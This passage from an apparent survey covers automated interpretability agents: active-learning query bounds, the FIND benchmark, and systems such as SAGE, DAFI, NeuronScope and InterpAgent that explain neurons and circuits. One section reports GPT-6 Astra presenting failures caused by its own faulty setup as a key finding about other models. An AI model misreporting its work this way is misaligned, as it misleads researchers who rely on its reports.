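Now suppose the function returns 0 everywhere except on five consecutive numbers, where it returns 10. A query that returns 0 rules out only the few intervals that contain that point, and it doesn't show whether to look left or right. To be sure of finding a 10, the explainer has to query about every fifth number, which takes about 51 queries ($256/5$).

Adaptive choice can't reduce this number. Every answer before the first hit is 0, so the explainer could have chosen all the inputs up to that point in advance. After a hit, adaptive choice helps a great deal. The left end of the interval can be in only five places, and bisection finds it in at most three queries.

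Researchers in active learning, which studies programs that choose the examples they want labelled, have proved general versions of both results. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of inputs on which the learner's final answer may be wrong. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states that learning a single threshold takes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels if the examples arrive at random, but only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with bisection. Savings of this size are typical only for fairly simple kinds of function and favourable noise.

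For a hidden interval, choosing the examples doesn't give the same saving. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier result that a learner which can only request labels needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them, however it chooses. Given one point inside the interval, the learner needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because it can then bisect towards each end. Five numbers out of 257 are about 2% of the range, and $1/0.02 = 50$, which agrees with the count above.

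Algorithms for these problems often follow a fixed pattern until they find an example with a different label, and then choose queries based on the results. One in *MaxiMin Active Learning in Overparameterized Model Classes* (2019) queries the midpoint of the largest gap between the points it has tried, so its early queries are evenly spaced. When it finds a point with the opposite label, it bisects the space between the two. In an example from *Activized Learning* (2011), the learner first uses half its allotted labels on examples in the order they arrive. If all of them are negative, it returns a function that is always negative.

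### From numbers to words

Finding a detector's concept is much like finding a hidden interval, although words don't lie on a line. A detector for lighthouses returns almost 0 for "dog", "love" and "television", and none of these results points towards lighthouses.

GPT-4's first six words in its investigation of road transport were "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and by luck one of them, "car", returned 0.98. It then tried 19 more words, including a bus (0.98), a motorcycle (0.95), a helicopter (0.001) and a submarine (0.001), and concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right but slightly too broad, since "train" had returned only 0.13.

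Suppose an agent tries 25 words and each has a 10% chance of belonging to the hidden concept. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93 .$$

If each randomly chosen word has a 1% chance of matching a narrow concept, the chance of at least one match in 25 words is only 0.22. A language model doesn't choose words at random, but it favours common ones. Schwettmann and colleagues report that the models tended to begin with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a detector for arachnids or the New York Times. They conclude that the breadth of the search limits these agents. Providing two relevant examples removes this problem, and GPT-3.5 with examples did about as well on concepts as GPT-4.

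Informative inputs are easier to guess for the relation functions. Of the 25 basic relations, 11 take a country or a city as input, so an agent that tries a varied list of words has a good chance of finding one that works. This probably helps explain why GPT-4 reached 0.78 without examples. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 reached only 0.37 on the same functions, though GPT-3.5 also averaged just 2.1 rounds of queries.

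A set of examples can fit more than one relation. If a function returns Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan, it might be returning the capital or the largest city. An agent that notices this can try Australia, whose capital is Canberra and whose largest city is Sydney. A fixed set separates the two relations only if it happens to include such a country. In FIND, letting GPT-4 choose its own inputs after seeing examples raised its success on relations from 0.74 to 0.92, the clearest benefit of experimentation in that benchmark.

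### Each new concept needs its own first hit

When a unit responds to two unrelated concepts, an agent can find one and map it precisely without learning anything about the other, just as it can with a function that has two hidden intervals. SAIA had this difficulty with models that depended on either of two attributes.

Beygelzimer and colleagues propose letting a learner make search queries as well as request labels for examples it chooses. A search query requests a single example that contradicts every hypothesis the learner still considers possible. For instance, someone building a hate speech filter could find the first positive examples through a web search and later look for hate speech the filter missed.

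Their algorithm, LARCH, alternates between the two:

1. It starts with the hypothesis that the function is never active and searches for a counterexample. Any active point will do.
2. It considers single intervals that contain this point and uses ordinary queries to narrow down the ends.
3. It searches for a point that none of the remaining hypotheses gets right. This could be an active point outside the interval or an inactive point inside it.
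4. If the search finds one, the algorithm allows more intervals and narrows them down in the same way. If the search finds none and the ends are precise enough, it stops.

For $k$ intervals, LARCH needs at most $k + \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ searches, and the number of ordinary queries is polynomial in $k$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This guarantee requires a search that always finds a counterexample if one exists. A corpus search for exemplars can miss one, because if one concept activates a neuron more strongly than another, the weaker concept may not appear among the top inputs. An agent that generates its own inputs has no guarantee either, because it finds a second concept only if it generates inputs that test for it.

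The kind of question also matters. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) studies learners that can ask whether all points in a range have a given label. Such a learner can find $k$ intervals among $n$ points using on the order of $k \log n$ questions. In the example with five hidden numbers, it could ask whether everything from −128 to 0 is inactive and bisect from there, finding the start of the interval in 8 questions instead of about 50.

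Language models allow a rough version of this. The activations for one long passage show how a neuron responds to hundreds of words at once, although each word appears only in that passage's context. An ordinary pipeline does this on a large scale when it runs the model over a corpus, and one pass can record every neuron in the model. An agent that guesses single words does the same search much more slowly, and for only one neuron.

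In 15% of FIND's basic numeric functions, the function returns random values close to its average on a hidden interval. Some of these intervals extend to the end of the range, while the others are 5 to 20 units long. The agent's prompt mentions that the function may behave differently on some interval, but doesn't give the interval's location.

The relation functions with exceptions pose a similar problem. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the explainer almost always missed the exception, probably because it tried too few inputs. This barely lowered its score, because only two of the ten test items came from the exception, and a description that leaves out an exception such as South America can still match the other eight.

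### A correct sweep and a wrong answer

One investigation shows an agent with all the data it needed and the wrong conclusion. The hidden function was

$$f(x) = -4.5 \tanh\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x - 5.7)\right) + 5.2 ,$$

which is close to 9.7 on the left, close to 0.7 on the right, and falls steeply around $x = 5.7$.

GPT-4 first queried the ends and the middle of the range. The function returned 9.7 at −128, 9.69995 at 0 and 0.7 at 128. GPT-4 then tried a few more points, including 50, where the function returned 0.7, and correctly reasoned that the value changed somewhere between −50 and 50. It then queried every whole number in that range. The function returned 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, which located the drop to within a few units.

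GPT-4 nevertheless reported that the function is 9.7 for inputs up to −6, falls between −6 and 0, and is 0.7 for inputs above 0. It also described some noise in the fall, though the function has none. The value it had measured at 0 in the first round contradicted this answer.

GPT-4 went wrong when it read the results. Its choice of inputs was inefficient but did no harm. The values at 0 and 50 had already placed the drop in one of 50 gaps, so bisection could have found it in six queries instead of the sweep's 101. But the sweep took one round and bisection would have taken several, so an agent that can query many numbers at once may reasonably prefer the sweep.

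A simple program could have caught the mistake without new queries or any judgement about what to try next. FIND requires the agent to write code that reproduces the function, and GPT-4's code returns 0.7 at 0, where the recorded value is 9.7. Running the code on every point already tested would have shown errors of more than 2 at the ten integers from −3 to 6.

FIND's own scoring is too lenient to catch it. For numeric functions, it compares the explainer's code $g$ with the true function using

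$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}$$

and counts anything below 0.1 as a success. Over the whole numbers from −128 to 128, GPT-4's code has an error of about 0.04, so it passes. The code is badly wrong near the drop but right on most of the range.

Code that misses a hidden interval can also pass. If the function is $|x|$ but the five numbers around zero return 64, the average value, instead, code that ignores the interval has an error of only 0.014. GPT-4's success rate on numeric functions was 0.33, and some of those successes may have missed the feature that made the function hard.

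### How well newer models choose experiments

The models in FIND date from 2023, and newer models are much better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested 20 models released since 2023 on eight open-ended problems from AI research. Each model designed its own experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent wrote and ran the code for every model, so that programming ability wouldn't affect the scores.

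The main measure is how much computing time a model's experiments need to match a human expert's score. A model that needs half as much time as the expert gets a multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt on each problem as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems, but all of it is above 1.

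By this measure, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, as newer models reach good results with much less experimentation. The final quality of their results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

TasteVal gives each model a problem that people have already chosen. An agent investigating a neuron is in a similar position once it has an active input and a few hypotheses to separate, so the results suggest that current models would use the freedom to choose the next input much better than GPT-4 did in 2023. The results don't show how well a model would find the first active input for an unfamiliar neuron, because none of them come from that kind of search.

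Evaluations of larger pieces of work are less favourable. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met that standard.

An earlier round of the same project produced an error much like the misplaced drop. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. Hong and colleagues also found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

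Two other evaluations tested whether agents could produce new research results. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes agents that had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. On two such papers, the agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

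These tasks are far larger than explaining one neuron, and an agent that can't invent a training method may still label features well. The pilot experiment is more relevant to neurons, because an interpretability agent can make the same mistake on a small scale. MAIA's faulty images are one example. Test sentences that are too short to activate a feature would be another, because the agent may take the lack of activation as evidence against a correct explanation. Including in every batch an input that has already activated the unit would help detect some of these failures. If that input also fails to activate the unit, the fault is probably in the experiment.

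## Do feature explanations improve when a pipeline tests and revises them?

Bills and colleagues added a revision stage to their pipeline for explaining neurons. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its explanation, the pipeline measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the explanation using the results. OpenAI said that revision raised the scores but didn't say by how much. Several later systems build on the same idea and report figures for the effect.

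### How SAGE tests a hypothesis

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe a loop for explaining sparse autoencoder features, with GPT-5 in every role:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten exemplars that activate the feature most and proposes several hypotheses. At least one has to be about what should not activate the feature.
2. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
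3. The program runs the text through the subject model and records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 gives one of four verdicts. "Accept" and "reject" end the testing of that hypothesis. "Refine" means that the hypothesis was partly right, so GPT-5 rewrites it along with its test. "Refute" keeps the hypothesis, despite the name, and asks for a different test to find out why the prediction failed.
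5. Once SAGE has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or has run out of turns, GPT-5 reviews the evidence. It can ask for a few more tests, in up to three reviews, and then combines the accepted hypotheses into a final explanation.

SAGE is a loop of fixed stages, although Han and colleagues call it an agent. GPT-5 writes the test texts and chooses the verdicts, but the designers decided what follows each verdict and supplied only one kind of experiment. GPT-5 can't, for example, suppress the feature to see how the output changes.

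The loop can still correct a label with very few tests. Neuronpedia labeled one feature of Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", measured no activation on either, and concluded that the feature responds to "can't". For another feature, SAGE confirmed that it responds to locks in program code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE then found that the feature did not activate on "He turned the lock on the door".

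### Results on 120 features

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's single-pass method, using GPT-5 to write the explanations for both. They sampled ten features from each of four layers in three subject models.

They used two measures. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the explanation alone, and a sentence succeeds if it activates the feature at more than half the highest level in the ten exemplars. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on text the explainer hasn't seen.

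| Subject model | Layer | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
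| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Generative accuracy rose in all twelve rows, from an average of 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy rose less, from an average of 0.64 to 0.71, and didn't change in one row. Each row covers only ten features, so the averages are more reliable than any single row.

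SAGE accepts a hypothesis when text written from it activates the feature. Its larger gain is in generative accuracy, which repeats that test with new text and includes no text that should leave the feature inactive. If a feature responded to every contraction with "n't", the explanation "can't" would get a perfect score because every sentence written from it would activate the feature. OpenAI's scoring has the opposite weakness, as it rarely catches explanations that are too broad. Predictive accuracy uses text with high, medium and low activations, so a narrow explanation can lose points. The smaller gain, in predictive accuracy, is therefore the better guide to how much more of each feature's behaviour SAGE describes.

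The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from testing. SAGE calls GPT-5 many times per feature and can put several accepted hypotheses into one long explanation, whereas the single-pass method makes one attempt. A closer comparison would give GPT-5 the same number of calls without the activation results. The number of starting hypotheses seems to matter little, since predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five and 0.667 with fifteen.

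Neither measure involves a human reader, and some of SAGE's explanations are hard to follow. One begins "Expository-definition scaffolding (endowed-with PPs and predicate coordination". GPT-5 may be able to write suitable sentences from that, but most people would need an example.

### Adding near misses

Detecting whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow requires text from just outside the range it covers. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use a similarity search to find close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the "don't stop" feature, such a search could return a sentence about a bus stop without anyone planning that test. A fixed rule can therefore supply some of the counterexamples that random sampling misses. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi found that close negatives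 refuted explanations more effectively, and that their tree-based revision method improved explanation quality.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, build near misses into the score. A language model writes one set of prompts that should activate the feature and another set, close in meaning, that should not. If $A$ is the share of the first set that activates the feature and $B$ is the share of the second that doesn't, the input score is their harmonic mean:

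$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B} .$$

For the feature that responds only to "can't", with the explanation "contractions with 'n't'", a quarter of the activating prompts might use "can't" while none of the near misses activate the feature. Then $A = 0.25$, $B = 1$ and $S = 0.4$. If a feature instead responds to all such contractions and the explanation mentions only "can't", all the activating prompts activate the feature, but so do near misses such as "won't", so $B$ and $S$ both fall to 0.

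DAFI, an agent from Liu and colleagues, chooses which part of an explanation to revise and what to test next, for up to ten rounds. On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, revision raised the input score from 82.1% to 91.4%. DAFI can also start without corpus exemplars by putting candidate words from the model's vocabulary into a short template and recording which activate the feature. Revision raised the score of first drafts based on this evidence from 72.7% to 88.5%. The gain from revision was larger when the first draft was worse.

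SAGE scored 78.3% on this measure, lower than DAFI's first drafts from corpus exemplars. A tested and revised explanation can therefore score lower than another system's untested draft when the measure includes near misses. This doesn't show that SAGE's revisions made its explanations worse, because the two systems also give the backbone different instructions. DAFI also has an advantage in the final comparison, since it receives the input score as feedback while it works.

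DAFI also intervenes on features to find out how they affect the output. A feature might activate on words about cats and make words such as "cute" more likely. Among features for which DAFI had reliable descriptions of both what activates them and how they affect the output, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. SAGE only measures activations, so it can't detect such a difference however many times it revises its explanations.

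### Putting the feedback into training

Developers can use the test results to train a better explainer instead of running a loop for every feature. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on Neuronpedia's labels to describe a feature from its direction alone. The model then wrote several candidate explanations for each new feature, and another language model wrote texts from each candidate. The candidate whose texts activated the feature most strongly became the preferred answer, and a plausible candidate whose texts activated it clearly less became the rejected one. Training on these pairs makes the explainer more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. The researchers did this twice, using the improved explainer to write the candidates for the second round.

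For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia's default label was about coding syntax and web development. A text written from that label didn't activate the feature at all. The trained explainer named the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a text written from its explanation activated the feature more strongly than any exemplar did.

He and colleagues tested the explainer on two layers in each of three models. It had the best generative accuracy in all six cases, beating the best competing labels by 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points, but it was trained to do well on nearly the same measure. The competitors included labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a separate measure of how well explanations capture activating inputs, the explainer was less than half a point ahead in two cases and two points behind in another. Its training reward also has the same weakness as SAGE's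 generative measure, because one strong activation is enough and near misses don't count. A trained explainer needs only one pass for a new feature, but no later step corrects a wrong explanation.

### Several explanations for one neuron

Revising a single phrase can't make it fit a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, unless the phrase becomes a list. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the explanation before revising it. GPT-4o writes long descriptions from the exemplars and breaks them into separate conditions, such as "activates on the '#' symbol". A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each one in up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round, and a simulator picks the best.

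NeuronScope doesn't generate new test texts for the subject model. During revision, GPT-4o receives only earlier explanations and their scores, which show whether a change helped but not which predictions failed. In SAGE's loop, by contrast, GPT-5 receives the result that "won't" produced no activation and can use it to work out what to change.

The researchers studied 200 neurons in each of four layers in three models. NeuronScope found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the Llama layers and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma and Qwen. These averages count groups of descriptions, and they depend on how GPT-4o worded its first drafts and how the program grouped them. In its first draft for one Llama neuron, GPT-4o described the neuron as responding strongly to words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". None of the six final explanations mentions calculation, and three are about the "#" symbol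 or the start of a code comment.

Revision raised the simulation score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. However, the unrevised explanation was a single candidate, chosen because it lay near the centre of its group. The revised one was the best of up to 40, chosen by the same kind of score that the paper reports. Picking the highest of many scores raises the result even if no candidate is truly better. If 40 equally good explanations had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected lead of the best over the average would be

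$$\mathbb{E}[\max] - \mu \approx 2.16\,\sigma .$$

With $\sigma = 0.03$, that is a lead of 0.065, about the size of the reported gains. If the real $\sigma$ is smaller, revision would account for more of the gains. To find out, researchers could generate 40 candidates without feedback, as Transluce's best-of-$k$ pipeline does with 25, and compare the best one with the best revised explanation on text not used to select either.

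### Finding features before explaining them

All these systems start with a neuron or feature that someone has already picked. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which can also start from a request such as "find features related to Spanish". It runs groups of prompts through the subject model, records every feature's activation, and uses a statistical test to find features that are more active on one group than on the others. It then drops features with small differences, and a language model screens the rest. Screening kept 30 of the 753 candidates for Germanic languages and 6 of the 3,394 for Semitic languages.

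InterpAgent's search can find only features that distinguish the groups of prompts it receives. In a small model trained on Python code, researchers had manually identified four neurons that help the model close quotation marks. The search recovered two of them. It missed another that responds to both single and double quotes and so doesn't distinguish the two groups.

A feature that separates two groups may be responding to something incidental. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested features that appeared to track reasoning because they were more active on reasoning text. They inserted telltale tokens into non-reasoning text and had a language model write counterexamples. They found no feature that tracked reasoning itself. In such cases, a pipeline should withdraw the label, since better wording wouldn't help.

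### Do revised explanations beat the original?

After finding a feature, InterpAgent writes two sets of prompts for each hypothesis, 12 that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It ranks the competing hypotheses on seven metrics, averages the ranks, and revises in response to the weakest metrics.

Some of these metrics are less useful than they appear. The p-value and the effect size both describe the difference between the feature's activations on the two sets of prompts. Another metric, adapted from fuzzing, marks one or two random tokens in an activating text and raises the explanation's score when a language model labels them as the cause of the activation. Random tokens usually aren't the cause, so a precise explanation should often score poorly, while a vague one might not.

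Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared a single-pass explanation with up to four revisions of it. A revised version ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the backbone, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that revision consistently beats the single-pass baseline.

But the baseline has one chance to rank first and the revisions have up to four. If all five explanations are equally good and luck decides the ranking, the baseline wins one time in five, and a revised version wins the other 80%. If the four revisions are near-copies that also get the same scores, they behave like a single competitor, and the baseline should win about half the time. The paper's results for each round make it possible to compare the baseline's wins with both possibilities:

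| Backbone | Features | Baseline wins | Expected if all five are equal | Expected if the revisions share one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | about 620 | 320 | 800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 62 | 60 | 150 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 10 | 12 | 30 |

With Gemini and Claude, the baseline won almost exactly as often as it would if revision made no difference and the five scores were independent. With GPT-4o mini, it won nearly twice as often, which would mean a typical revision was worse than the original. Judged by the last column, revision helped with all three backbones, and by a wide margin with Gemini and Claude.

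One of the paper's examples suggests that the 20% standard is closer to the truth. For a feature that responds to informal French, two of the revised explanations are nearly identical, and both describe informal French phrases in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. Yet their effect sizes were 2.24 and −0.72, and the negative value means the feature was more active on the prompts that weren't supposed to activate it. The pipeline tests each explanation on its own set of prompts, so a near-copy can score better by chance. One feature isn't enough to show which standard is right, but it does show how much scores can vary between explanations with the same meaning.

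If revision steadily improved the explanations, later rounds should also win more often than earlier ones. With Gemini, the share of wins in one layer fell from 27% for the first revision to 13% for the fourth. With Claude, it rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference of only four features. The rise was clearest with GPT-4o mini, from 6% to 23% in one layer and from 9.1% to 18.1% in the other, although no revision won as often as the baseline.

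Revision can still improve the explanations of individual features. The original explanation of the French feature mentioned technology and troubleshooting but not French, and all four revisions added French. For another feature, all the revisions ranked below the original explanation, which was about medical research. They changed the topic to pharmacology and geometry and then added Spanish word forms.

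Marin-Llobet and Ferrando could measure the average effect of revision by choosing one revision in advance, such as the last, and comparing it with the baseline on the same new prompts. If revision made no difference, the baseline would then win half the time.

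## Does an agent explain circuit components better than a single pass?

Circuit components allow a more direct test of whether letting an agent choose its own experiments helps. Haklay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 in two systems, using the same tools on circuits that other researchers had already localised. In one, it worked as an agent and chose its own experiments on each component, while in the other it read a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. The agent did only about as well as the single pass.

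### The tools and the two systems

An attention pattern gives the weight a head puts on each earlier token at a given position, and these weights add up to 1. For example, at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head might put a weight of 0.8 on "Mary". The pattern shows where the head reads from but not what it does with the information.

The logit lens gives a rough idea of what the head does. A model normally turns its internal activity into word probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies this final step to activity $h$ from an earlier point:

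$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h)) .$$

Here LN rescales the activity as the model would before its output, $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Mary" gets the highest probability for a head's output, the head is probably making the model more likely to predict "Mary". A component can matter without favouring any sensible word, because its output may be a signal that only later components use.

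The third tool is activation patching, which here reports the change in the probabilities of the next words.

The agent started with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts from the task. It then wrote its own prompts and had to run some patching experiments. It stopped when it judged its hypothesis good enough, after an average of 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. The single pass received attention patterns, logit-lens results and patching results for ten prompts. Its patching used ten counterfactuals drawn at random from the task's dataset. For each system, another call to Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, without running new experiments.

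### Scoring against published roles

Haklay and colleagues compared the results with six published analyses, in which experts had sorted the components into groups and described each group's role. GPT-5 acted as the judge. It read a description from one of the systems and picked the published role that fitted best. There were three measures:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose descriptions the judge matches to the right published role.
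- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the description of each group.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. A program pairs the system's groups with the published groups in the way that makes the most components match, and reports the share that do.

The second measure is an average over the system's groups. If there are $G$ groups, and $r_g$ of the $n_g$ components in group $g$ really have the role that the judge picked for that group, the accuracy is

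$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{r_g}{n_g} .$$ Suppose the judge matches a group of four heads to "name movers" and three of them really are name movers. That group scores 0.75. If the only other group is a single head with the right role, the average is 0.875.

This measure gives every group equal weight, so it can favour small groups. The third measure counteracts this bias. If a system put each of the 18 heads from the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in its own group, at most six of those groups could match, because there are only six published groups.

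Neither system consistently matched the experts, and the open-ended agent did not consistently outperform the single pass. Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models choose experiments much more efficiently, so a newer agent might do better. The comparison could also have failed to detect a real improvement.

### Experiments that can't raise the score

Both systems began with much of the same evidence, which was sometimes enough to explain a component. In the IOI circuit, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is a name mover, which copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. In the agent's starting results, this head put attention weights of 0.81 to 0.87 on the recipient in three prompts, and the logit lens often gave that name a probability above 0.9. Before running any experiment, the agent proposed that the head identifies the recipient and promotes that name. The judge would probably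 have matched this hypothesis to the name movers.

The agent then tried other verbs, a different order of names, a third person, and companies instead of people. It concluded that the head works only for human names. This may be useful to know, but the judge has to pick one of six published roles, none of which includes such a limit, so the description would score the same without it.

Mistakes of detail can go unnoticed for the same reason. The agent concluded that head 9.9 carries structural information rather than a name's identity, because patching hadn't transferred specific names. In the published account, the head copies the name it attends to. Several heads do this, so patching just one may not be enough to change the model's answer.

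The agent probably also made a mistake in its first experiment. It asked for attention at position 10 in three new sentences, but "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" is one word longer than the other two. Unless a name takes up more than one token, position 10 can't be the last word in all three.

Haklay and colleagues think that the agent's ability to test and refine hypotheses is a key advantage and that their evaluation doesn't reward it. The head 9.9 run supports their view of the evaluation, but it also shows that more testing can add errors.

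Parkhamchuk and Payne found a similar tie for sparse autoencoder features. Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write test sentences, turn a feature up or down, and score its own drafts. It averaged 81.6% on 27 features, compared with 83.8% for EleutherAI's pipeline. Human experts who could test prompts and steer the model scored 67.6%. For one feature, the pipeline's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%.

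The experts' labels scored low, but the experts wrote them to meet other criteria, such as covering edge cases and describing effects on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne take the low scores as weak evidence of a ceiling on what such scores can measure, but the scores are better evidence that the scorer doesn't reward meeting those criteria. The agent also sometimes replaced a correct explanation with a worse one. In one run, it reworded its explanation 45 times for a gain of 2%, without investigating further.

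### Few roles to choose from

Guessing is easier when there are few possible answers, so the last column below gives the component accuracy a system would get by describing every component as a member of the largest published group. This equals the share of components in that group.

| Task | Subject model | Components | Published groups | Share in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
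| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

In the acronym task, the model reads "The Chief Executive Officer" and "CE" and has to add "O". In the coloured objects task, it reads a list of objects with their colours and has to name the colour of one. The entity tracking task is similar, but uses objects in labelled boxes.

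In the Greater-Than task, either system can sort components into the published groups with almost no experimentation, because one group contains only attention heads, the other contains only MLP layers, and each system is given the component's type. Both systems are also given the token position to study. In the IOI task, duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and name movers act at the last word, so the position alone rules out some roles.

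Claude could also guess how a circuit might work. When Haklay and colleagues gave it one entity-tracking prompt and asked about the circuit, it said it knew of no published findings, but proposed that some heads link each object to its box, others process the question, and later ones retrieve the object. This is broadly what the experts had found. Its guess about location was less accurate, as it suggested that retrieval typically happens in layers 8 to 11, while the published heads for this step are in layers 14 to 29.

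### What the backbone remembered

Claude already knew much of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Asked to describe it from memory, with no tools or web access, it named the paper and listed heads by layer and number. It correctly placed all 16 heads from five of the six published groups, but also added two wrong heads to the duplicate-token group.

During the experiments, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms. One exception was the single-pass system's description of head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the published roles perfectly, even though the backbone could list most of them. A researcher reading only the explanations could easily have missed the memorisation.

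Haklay and colleagues confirmed direct recall only for IOI, and memory of that circuit can't account for the two systems tying across all the tasks. Memory would help explain the tie if both systems had also recalled the other circuits.

The judge, GPT-5, could also recall part of the circuit. It correctly identified heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers but got other heads wrong. The agent's summary for head 9.9 begins with the layer and head number. Unless the researchers took the easy precaution of removing such numbers before judging, GPT-5 could have chosen a head's role from memory.

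### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude used the experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with shuffled versions of themselves:

$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled} .$$

Shuffling assigns the probabilities in logit lens results to the wrong tokens. It also rearranges the weights in attention patterns and the changes in probability in patching results. The results are intact at $\alpha = 0$ and completely scrambled at $\alpha = 1$. The researchers ran both systems on the IOI task with three random seeds at each of seven noise levels.

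Accuracy barely fell until $\alpha$ passed 0.7, then dropped substantially for both systems. This drop rules out memory as the only source of the answers, because scrambling the results would have made little difference if Claude had just recited the published roles.

The steady accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because Claude could have either relied on memory or recovered the pattern from the noisy results. Suppose the logit lens gives the recipient's name a probability of 0.9 before noise is added. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the name keeps 0.27, and a random token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 gets 0.63. If the program shuffles each result separately, the top token changes from prompt to prompt, but the recipient's name stays second. A reader who compares ten such lists can work out what the head does without any knowledge of the circuit.

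Claude could still be relying heavily on memory despite the drop at high noise levels. It could recall a head's role and check it against the results, which would confirm the memory if intact but contradict it if scrambled. The agent's instructions also require it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might follow scrambled results even if it remembered the right answer.

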